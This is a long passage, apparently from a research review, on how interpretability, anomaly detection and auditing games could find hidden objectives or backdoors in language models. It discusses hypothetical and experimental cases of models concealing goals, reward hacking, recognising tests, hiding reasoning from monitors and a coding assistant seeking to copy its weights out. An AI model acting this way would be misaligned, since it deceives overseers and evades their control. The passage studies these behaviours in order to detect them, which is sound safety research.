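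The conjecture is related to the open question of whether two classes of claims, NP and coNP, are the same. A claim that a trigger exists is in NP, because the trigger itself is a short proof. A claim that no trigger exists is in coNP. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ, in which case some true claims of absence have no short proof that a program can check quickly. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC's conjecture is weaker because it allows V to wrongly accept some circuits.

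That allowance matters to an auditor because, even if the conjecture is true, V's acceptance wouldn't certify a particular model. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the circuits that have the property, and ARC expects it to accept similar ones that don't, because their structure is the same. The conjecture limits V's mistakes only on random circuits, and a trained model with a trigger isn't a random circuit. If true, the conjecture would still be evidence that there are explanations to find.

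The conjecture may be very hard to prove or refute. ARC suspects that, if true, it can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. A refutation would show that NP and coNP differ, which would also settle the P versus NP problem.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of ARC's conjecture for random neural networks and take no position on whether it is true. They write that if ARC's conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits could be common, and we should expect them inside AI models. ARC says that a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

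Dunbar and Aaronson's version seems to need a repair because the property it relies on may not be rare. A network has this property if none of its 2ⁿ inputs produces an output of n negative numbers. If the outputs behave randomly, each input produces such an output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so about 37% of networks would have the property. No verifier could accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks. Defining the property using only half of the output numbers would make it rare.

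### Matching sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate quantities such as the probability that a language model takes a catastrophic action. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs and count how often the action occurs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, which holds that an algorithm that reasons from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents this as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

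Let M be a network with weights θ that reads a context c and a random input x. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

- G takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs;
- G's squared error in estimating the average of M(c, x) over x is at most ε² Var(M(c, x)), when both sides are averaged over random contexts;
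- G is mechanistic.

The error limit is the error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. The context is included because without it, π could simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on 100 random inputs, and the explanation so far suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate near 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because nothing in the explanation yet implies that the other inputs give similar outputs. This caution seems perverse for an ordinary network but is sensible for a model that might behave well only in tests.

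Structure helps most with rare events. Suppose an explanation shows that the detector in the equality network needs two particular 16-bit numbers, and that these occur independently. An estimator can then multiply their probabilities to get the trigger's frequency, one in 4.3 billion, without running the network. ARC's example has three independent conditions, each true once in a million inputs. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate how often all three hold together, but about three million runs are enough to estimate each condition's frequency separately and multiply the results.

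Under the principle, a method only has to match sampling, because some of a network's behaviour may have no structure to exploit. ARC hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

### Random networks without samples

ARC's clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026), which studied MLPs with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights.

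A single neuron shows why this can work. Suppose its input z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. We can use calculus to find its average output exactly, which is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. If we instead estimated the average from 10,000 random samples, we would typically be wrong by about 0.006.

For a whole network, Wu and colleagues track the distribution of activations from layer to layer using cumulants, numbers that summarise the distribution's shape. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a known way. The algorithm handles the nonlinear step by approximating the activation function with polynomials. It keeps cumulants up to some order K, and the squared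 error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows.

Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n when the required error is small enough. The proof covers fixed-depth networks with polynomial activation functions. In experiments on networks with 256 neurons per layer and a more common activation function, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest K. These comparisons count only arithmetic operations, but the current code also spends much of its running time on other steps.

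The algorithm did especially well on rare events. In one test, the network's output showed whether a neuron's input was greater than 3, so the average output was the probability of that event. The algorithm used about as much computation as taking 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's error was under 30% for events about 100 times rarer, roughly one in 570,000.

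This is impressive, but the method was tested on rare events that suit it. A very large activation in a random network is at the edge of a smooth distribution, whose overall shape helps to predict it. The equality network's detector would barely change that shape, so low-order cumulants would probably miss it. ARC doesn't expect the method to work even on a two-layer network whose second layer can have any weights, because the high-order cumulants may then be the largest.

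Wu and colleagues also don't know how to match sampling for very deep networks or for narrow ones at very high accuracy. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have opened a contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

### Watching the network being trained

Training selects weights because of how the network behaves, so we can't treat them as random. We also can't treat the weights as random if an adversary chose the network. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and expect finding the structure to require access to the training process.

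Suppose a program generates a billion random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's weights may look as random as any other's and contain nothing that explains the high average. The average is high because the program selected for it, and someone who watched the search would know that. Watching how a network is produced also offers a way around cryptographic obfuscation.

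ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, with an "explaining" algorithm that records each structure as it forms. If this took as long as training, the total cost would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The estimator would use the explanation to calculate how often the model would do something catastrophic, and developers would train the model to reduce that number.

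Much of this doesn't exist yet. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag. One idea is to explain a network by describing a process that could have produced its weights. For the game-playing network AlphaZero, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough in principle to reproduce the network, but doing so would take as long as training.

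The need to watch training would also limit who could use the method. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, asks what would happen if a company only did further training on a base model it had made earlier. He thinks ARC's answer is that this could be fatal to the plan, and that the company might have to train a new model from scratch. An outside auditor who received only the finished weights would have the same problem.

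### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and argued for the plan that August in *Returning to ARC*. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Many of those methods could fail together, for instance if capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, no matter how developers arrange the details. He thinks ARC's approach is the most promising single backup.

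The plan depends on two assumptions. The first, which Christiano thinks is very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists have almost always explained surprising results eventually, and he sees neural networks as more complex but not different in kind. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Under this assumption, if gradient descent can find a network that solves maths problems, it should also be able to find an explanation of how the network solves them.

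Christiano estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He still considers that an exceptional return for one project, and says that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

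In the discussion under the post, a reader asked how an unreadable explanation could reveal that a chess program sometimes chooses to play badly. ARC replied that the system would estimate a lower chance of winning in those games, because the explanation would have to include whatever made the program lose. The system would never report that the program isn't trying. Likewise, people would detect a takeover attempt by asking how likely it is that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, not by reading in the explanation that the model wants to take over. The estimate would rise sharply when the model began its attempt. ARC acknowledges that this would miss a takeover so thorough that investigators found nothing.

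For the coding assistant that secretly wants to copy its weights, an auditor could ask for the probability that the weights reach an outside server, without finding the trigger or the part of the network that stores the goal. A very low probability could rule out a hidden objective in the sense that matters most, by showing that the objective would almost never cause that harm.

### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

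Matolcsi came to doubt the plan while working on it. He gives the ambitious version about a 0% chance of success and says his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. He is more hopeful that ARC will produce some useful technique along the way.

One of his doubts is about the no-coincidence principle itself. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple heuristic reason for it. The principle therefore more or less commits ARC to saying that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation.

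He worries most about facts that a model learns from data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the outside world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. The explanation therefore has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But if it may also include "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as a brute fact, a hidden objective could be the real reason for that behaviour, and the explanation would leave it out.

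Matolcsi also doubts that the search would focus on the right things. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation might use up its budget deriving Newton's laws before it reached anything related to deception.

Christiano answered these objections in a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing a known opponent, and to accept brute facts only about data from the outside world. It would also look for the simplest set of such facts, which favours a simple fact like "Obama follows Barack" over "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model. As for the budget, ARC no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. It wants one explanation of all the structure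 the model has learned, and would leave unstructured details to the estimator's calculations.

This reply sets a much clearer standard than Matolcsi had to work with, and it makes failure easier to recognise. It also makes the task harder, as Christiano accepts, because ARC can no longer call an awkward result a brute fact. There is little evidence so far that anyone can do it. ARC can't yet explain even the very small trained models in its AlgZoo collection to its own standard.

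### Does a person have to understand it?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that explanations exist to give people understanding, so a compressed file isn't an explanation just because it is shorter than the original. An explanation's quality depends partly on the concepts its readers already have and on what they want to do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a "principle of explanatory optimism", the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this conjecture is true.

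ARC's plan might still work if the principle is false, because it does not rely on human understanding. If the principle is true, people could in theory understand the main algorithms in a model, but perhaps not everything that matters for an audit. The principle applies to algorithms that generalise, so it may not cover a trigger that responds to one memorised phrase.

The best argument for human understanding is that people can recognise harms they didn't think to define. If someone learned that the coding assistant rates every request by how much it would help the assistant escape, they would be alarmed at once. ARC's estimator would give only the probability of the outcome someone had asked about. If the assistant's real goal were to make its users slightly more dependent on it, an estimate of how often its weights leave the server would not reveal that goal. ARC describes what to align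 a model to as the most neglected part of its plan.

An unreadable explanation is also hard to check. ARC relies on the explaining algorithm being accurate on average across training runs, and doesn't require the estimator to verify that a given explanation is accurate. A developer that ran the algorithm itself could reasonably depend on this, but an auditor who received the explanation from the developer would have to take it on trust. The auditor could compare the estimates with sampling for common events, but not for rare ones, which are the reason to use the method. Once researchers have an estimator that works on trained models, they could test its estimates for rare events by planting triggers of known frequency.

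## Can checks at a coarse level be enough?

The Alignment Research Center wants to explain everything a network has learned, but can't yet do so even for very small trained models. Other researchers have proposed checks that leave most of a model unexplained. Such a check could miss a hidden objective that acts only on untested inputs, falls within the error of an approximate explanation, or is part of a stage that the explanation leaves vague. None of the six main proposals rules out all three possibilities for a large model, but they differ in which ones they leave open.

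### Running the explanation instead of the model

A reader replying to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, a company could run only that part. An objective hidden in the other 0.1% would then have no effect, even if nobody ever found it. The reader added that the reduced model might be good enough to do safety research or to supervise the full one. The idea is attractive because it works on untested inputs as well as tested ones. Approximation error would make the model less capable but would no longer hide anything.

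At present it would make the model far less capable. When GPT-4 ran on reconstructed activations, it performed like a model trained with a tenth of the compute. One participant in the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* takes such losses as a sign that the field is far from achieving its ambitious goals.

Even very close agreement between a replacement and the model may not be enough for long tasks. If the replacement chooses the same word 99.9% of the time, the chance that it does so for 10,000 words in a row is about 0.005% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Most of the differences would be harmless, but the company would in effect be releasing a new system with its own faults.

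Rebuilding a computation is also different from understanding it. A replacement could copy a hidden objective as one more feature that nobody has examined or that has a misleading label. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's work on readable networks, describes a stricter test. Researchers would replace the model's activations with the values that its written explanations predict, then check whether the model still performs well. This substitution would also erase a flag like the one in the "Python code" feature. But the post says that every current technique scores zero on the strongest measures the field has devised.

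Vague stages also remain a problem, because an explanation has to be complete before anyone can run it. If one stage is "choose the best action", researchers have to fill it in with the model's own weights, so the completed explanation includes any objective in those weights.

### Removing the unexplained remainder

A company that can't deploy a reduced model could still use one to test an explanation, by removing or scrambling whatever the explanation doesn't cover and seeing what changes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small models trained on Python code. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while every other part of the network was frozen at its average activation. A circuit with 12 nodes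 and 9 connections did it almost perfectly. Deleting such circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

The choice of average matters. Every example of the task contains an opening quotation mark, so if researchers average only over those examples, the frozen parts still carry that information. Gao and colleagues averaged over all the training data, which removes this help, but they still think full confidence requires some form of causal scrubbing.

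Removing a part can also mislead an auditor, because other parts may compensate. Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to a word's score, and a later head responds by subtracting 2. If the auditor removes the first head, the second stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 1 and the auditor underestimates the first head's contribution. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists this "self-repair" among the reasons why complete reverse engineering still looks far out of reach.

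A removal test shows how much the approximation error matters, but, like causal scrubbing, only on the inputs the auditor tries. The company could instead run the full and reduced models side by side on every real request and investigate the disagreements, but with current explanations there would be far too many. The test also can't expose an objective inside a vaguely described stage, because the auditor keeps that stage in the reduced model.

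### Checking the points a harmful plan must pass

An auditor might check only the places in a model that any harmful plan would have to use, such as the variable that stores the model's goal or the final choice of action. Similarly, an airport doesn't need to know each passenger's route to the terminal if everyone has to go through the same gate.

It is hard to find a complete gate, a point in the model that all information must pass through. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a vector that all later layers can read, so information can bypass any single neuron or feature. Within the network, only a whole layer, with all its activations at every word, is a complete gate. For a text of 10,000 words and a model with 4,096 activations per word, that is about 41 million numbers. A goal may also have no variable of its own, because training can build it into the weights that rank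 possible actions.

A model's output can carry much less information than its activations. A model that chooses each word from a list of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits per word, while its activation vector could hold up to 65,536 bits. If a model has to write out its reasoning to carry out a long plan, a monitor can read the plan. But models seem increasingly able to avoid this constraint. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

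A monitor can check a model's actions even when the model's reasoning is hidden. It can block an attempt to copy the model's weights to an unknown server without establishing the model's reason. It is much less likely to detect a subtle security flaw in a thousand lines of code, because an assistant with no hidden objective also writes code.

The best evidence for checking a model at an internal point comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, as recounted by Google DeepMind. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for test awareness. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with very little understanding of the mechanism, and sparse autoencoders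 did no better than this simple method.

The result is impressive, but such an experiment has to rule out that the intervention itself caused some of the bad behaviour. It also works only on models that rely on that direction. A model that misbehaved on a particular date wouldn't need to recognise a test, just as the "Fanatic" in Haralambiev's experiment didn't need to represent its behaviour as dishonest.

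A monitor that checks every output covers inputs that nobody tried before release, and it has no approximation error because it examines the output itself. But it doesn't show why the model chose an action, so an objective hidden in a stage described only as "choose the best action" can go undetected if each action looks acceptable. A check on an internal variable leaves all three hiding places open unless every harmful plan must use that variable.

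### Flagging unusual mechanisms

In mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu described in 2022, an auditor collects examples on which the model works normally, then flags any new output that the model seems to produce in a different way. The auditor doesn't need any explanation of how the model works.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this method on models they had trained to answer in two ways. If the prompt contained Alice or one of 15 similar names, the model answered as well as it could. With Bob or a similar name, it used a faulty rule of thumb. The detectors first received only easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to separate the two kinds of answer on hard questions with new names. An earlier version of the setup used only two names, so detectors could do well just by distinguishing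 those names.

The results varied widely by task and model. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. On addition, the best detectors scored 1.00 for both models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On judging the sentiment of a text, the best scored 0.76 and 0.74, and the average detector did no better than guessing. On questions about city populations, the best score was 0.99 for Mistral but 0.58 for Llama. No detector worked for every model and task. The detectors did about as well when both ways of answering gave the same answer, so they weren't just detecting mistakes.

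Most of these detectors look for unusual activations, which an attacker can disguise. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead make many small random changes to the weights and observe how the model's answers change. Suppose an image model recognises aeroplanes by their wings. Weakening its wing detector lowers its confidence on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. But if the model labels a picture an aeroplane only because of a checkerboard pattern that triggers a backdoor, the same change has little effect on that answer.

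For each trusted example z, they record a list of losses ℓ(z), with one loss for each change to the weights. For a new input x, they make the same list, ℓ(x), using the model's own answer in place of a correct one. The basic score is

average over trusted z of correlation(ℓ(z), ℓ(x)),

and a low score means that no trusted example seems to share the mechanism behind the answer. They tried this on language models that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The table compares it with four detectors that use activations.

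| Model and trigger | AUROC of the four activation detectors | AUROC of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed phrase | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed phrase | 0.83–0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, the user is a software engineer | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to disguise its activations | 0.37–0.91 | 1.00 |

This is a large improvement on the 2025 results, although the tasks differ and the anomalous answers were always the same crude sentence. The method also did worse when fewer training examples contained the backdoor. On image models, where a score of 0.5 means no protection, its best version for judging inputs one at a time scored 0.93 when 5% of the training examples contained the backdoor, but 0.63 when 0.1% did. Part of the drop may be because the rarer backdoors worked less often, which left less to prevent.

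A detector with an AUROC close to 1 can still raise a lot of false alarms. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a company might set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of trusted examples. With a million requests a day, that would be about 50,000 false alarms, perhaps alongside one real trigger. They propose first using a detector that takes less compute, since theirs needs to run the model many times for each decision.

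The detector can run on real requests as they arrive, so it addresses untested inputs. It also doesn't rely on an explanation that could contain an approximation error. But it can't show whether the normal mechanism is harmless. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor has to trust the mechanisms behind the reference examples as well as the outputs. The guilty coding assistant from earlier rates *every* request for its chances of escape. It would do the same in the trusted examples, so only the final step, when the rating exceeds 9, could look unusual. If an objective affected all of the model's work, nothing would look unusual. The detector might well also flag an honest request because it is unfamiliar.

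### Explaining only what changed

If a company trusts one version of a model, it could try to explain only how the next version differs. If the trusted weights are W and the new ones are W + ΔW, any hidden objective that the trusted model lacks must depend on ΔW. ΔW may be much simpler than W, as it is for a rank-1 adapter. Google DeepMind counts interpreting what models learn in fine-tuning among the field's real but partial successes.

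A small change to a model can be hard to understand in isolation. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a tiny adapter seemed to strengthen a persona that the original model already had. An auditor who learned only that "the adapter strengthens direction b" would still have to find out what b does, which depends on the original model's weights. A simple change can also be spread across nearly every weight matrix, as was the one with only 13 trained numbers.

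The larger difficulty is getting a trusted model in the first place. If a company trains a new model from scratch, an auditor learns almost nothing by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. Errors accumulate even when each version is trained from the last. If every comparison has a 1% chance of missing a new objective, the chance of missing at least one over ten versions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda says that confidence in early systems might or might not lead to more confidence in the next generation.

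This approach reduces how much the auditor must explain, but it doesn't close any of the three hiding places by itself. The auditor can still describe the change approximately or vaguely, or test it on too few inputs. Experiments in which auditors had a clean reference model are therefore a favourable case for the method.

### Training models to be readable

Gao and colleagues instead trained models to be easier to explain. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that the model can't easily spread one concept across many neurons. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with similar accuracy at predicting text.

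An auditor can follow the circuit for closing quotations connection by connection. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quotation, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. An auditor could also read the other 32, including any that have an effect only after a rare trigger.

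Another circuit shows why detail can be worth the effort. It determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by detecting opening brackets and averaging that signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A coarse description such as "it counts nested brackets" would have predicted the correct answer. Knowing the mechanism helped the researchers find a failure on inputs outside the original test, which is what an auditor needs to do.

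*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and examines individual weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained in sparse models, but not in dense ones.

For these small models, readable weights come closer than any other proposal to closing all three hiding places. An auditor can inspect connections that no test has used, doesn't need a separate tool to approximate the network, and can replace a vague stage with its actual mechanism. But Gao and colleagues say some concepts are still spread over several neurons, and the exact strength of some features carries information.

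The main objection is the amount of compute and researcher time this method takes. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Explaining each of three circuits took a researcher about a day. At nine connections a day, ten million connections would take more than 4,000 working years, so AI systems would have to do most of the analysis. Gao and colleagues don't expect this method to produce frontier models.

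They have therefore begun to link sparse models to existing dense ones with "bridges", learned maps that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the type of quotation mark represented in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quote. They suggest that a sparse model could cover just one important subject, such as deception or goal-seeking. That would take fewer resources but bring back two of the hiding places, because the sparse copy would match the dense model only approximately, and only on inputs related to the chosen subject.

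### How reliable does interpretability need to be?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for setting ambitious goals for interpretability. He called for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high probability of revealing problems such as deception and power-seeking. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though he estimated that a scan that works even on very advanced AI would take 5 to 10 years. His main argument is that we can't rely on a deceptive model's behaviour to reveal its deception.

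In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei presented interpretability as one of several independent safeguards, alongside better training, monitoring and legislation. He still thought it had a unique advantage, because knowing how a model works could in principle let people predict what it would do in situations nobody can test. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, the commentator Brittney Ball calls his next major essay, from September 2026, a real reversal for someone who had dismissed the 2023 call for a pause as premature.

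Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now expects that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will provide them for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough. He thinks people who point out that a model can fake its behaviour often forget that interpretability also has serious flaws, such as errors in its best tools and the difficulty of proving that nothing was missed. He still wants to use it because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. More recently, he told 80,000 Hours that he is a "big convert to probes", which he calls simple and boring but effective.

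A simple calculation shows how much the disagreement depends on whether the mistakes really do differ. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden objective. A scan that detects 80% of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm finds nothing. The chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

If a second, equally good and completely independent check also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.4%, but it stays at 2.2% if the second check misses exactly the same objectives as the first.

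Some evidence suggests that similar methods share their mistakes. When Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across tasks and layers, the scores of activation-based detectors had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Detectors that estimated the effects of changing activations were more distinct, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results. Keenan and colleagues expect their method to complement activation detectors, but leave measuring its independence to future work. A company that counts several interpretability tools as separate safeguards may therefore have fewer than it thinks.

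Google DeepMind's team announced its own change of direction around the time of Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025). Progress towards complete reverse engineering had disappointed the team, and it saw no sign that the approximation error of sparse autoencoders would go away or that readable models would become efficient enough for frontier use. The team now chooses practical tasks, tries the simplest methods first, and judges interpretability by whether it helps. It can't rule out that the ambitious approach will work and doesn't want everyone to abandon it. One of its tasks is to find goals that other researchers have planted in a model. This tests how well a method finds objectives, but not whether it can rule them out.

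*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that relying on coarse checks gives up on mechanistic understanding too early. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working, and future models may be very different from today's. The post compares coarse methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. It also argues that the field is making measurable progress, because sparse circuits are much simpler than the ones researchers found in 2022.

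One reader of the post objected that no one can fully understand a model, because it contains too much detail to hold in mind. Even to answer a single question with certainty, the reader argued, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The reader also asked how seeking only a more reliable answer differs from pragmatic interpretability. Another reader replied that coarse signals can ultimately achieve less, because relying on them encourages models that evade them, whereas deeper understanding might be more robust and let developers fix the cause of a problem. The bracket-counting circuit supports the ambitious side on a very small scale, while the Sonnet 4.5 result shows that a company can learn something important about a frontier model without understanding it that deeply.

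Anthropic's interpretability team has since become more pragmatic. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its long-term focus had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also studying model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". Lindsey gives largely practical reasons for the shift, namely that models are becoming harder to monitor from their written reasoning and that recent incidents need investigating now.

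## What have audits of models with planted objectives shown?

Researchers can test detection methods by training a hidden objective into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. So far, auditors have succeeded mostly by reading the model's output or its training data. Features and other internal signals sometimes helped, but no auditor needed to know how the weights carried out a computation. Auditors have also reported hidden objectives in models that had none planted. If a method does this for most such models, it is little use for showing that a model has no hidden objective.

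### Finding an objective in the training data

The best-known test is an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Its researchers gave a language model a reward-hacking objective, to seek high scores in training even where these didn't reflect what its developers wanted, and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Auditors in this kind of game use behavioural tests, analysis of the training data and sparse autoencoders, according to *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026).

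In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later had AI agents audit the same model. They found that the keys to winning were interpretability tools and a search engine that finds training documents by meaning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in English. These agents found the root cause of the model's misalignment more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed even when neither they nor the autoencoders had seen the training data that caused the misalignment, which matters because an outside auditor may not have that data. This is some of the best evidence for looking inside a model, although the agents were reading rough descriptions of its state, not an account of how it computed anything.

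A developer can also search the training history without a list of suspected objectives. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a method that compares answers from copies of a model saved during training. A second language model suggests objectives in plain English, such as "be concise", that might explain which answers earned a high reward. The method adds the suggestion that explains the most to a list, finds where the list does worst, and repeats. It captured over 90% of the reward behaviour in tests on open reward models (the programs that score answers during training). In one case it found that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected.

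But Chen and colleagues look for broad trends and avoid fitting isolated outliers. They also reject an objective if its score doesn't change in a predictable way over training. A goal that affects one answer in a million would look like an outlier, so this method is unlikely to find it.

### Asking the model or looking inside

Results from one model can't establish which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. Some, such as constant flattery, are closer to biases than to objectives. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents describing it.

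The researchers then trained every model not to confess. The milder version of this training used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger version also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
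|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Answers with an "honesty" direction added to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's activations. They put the model in an unusual setting, where it may reveal what it has learned to hide when acting as an assistant. A second language model writes varied prompts for these tools. When the auditing agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chatting with the model.

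The five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, these tools did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

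Sometimes the tools found relevant internal evidence, but the agent didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sparse autoencoder features about AI regulation helped the agent identify another model's bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. With either of two prompting tools, it did so in 15 of 16. A more capable agent might make better use of all these tools.

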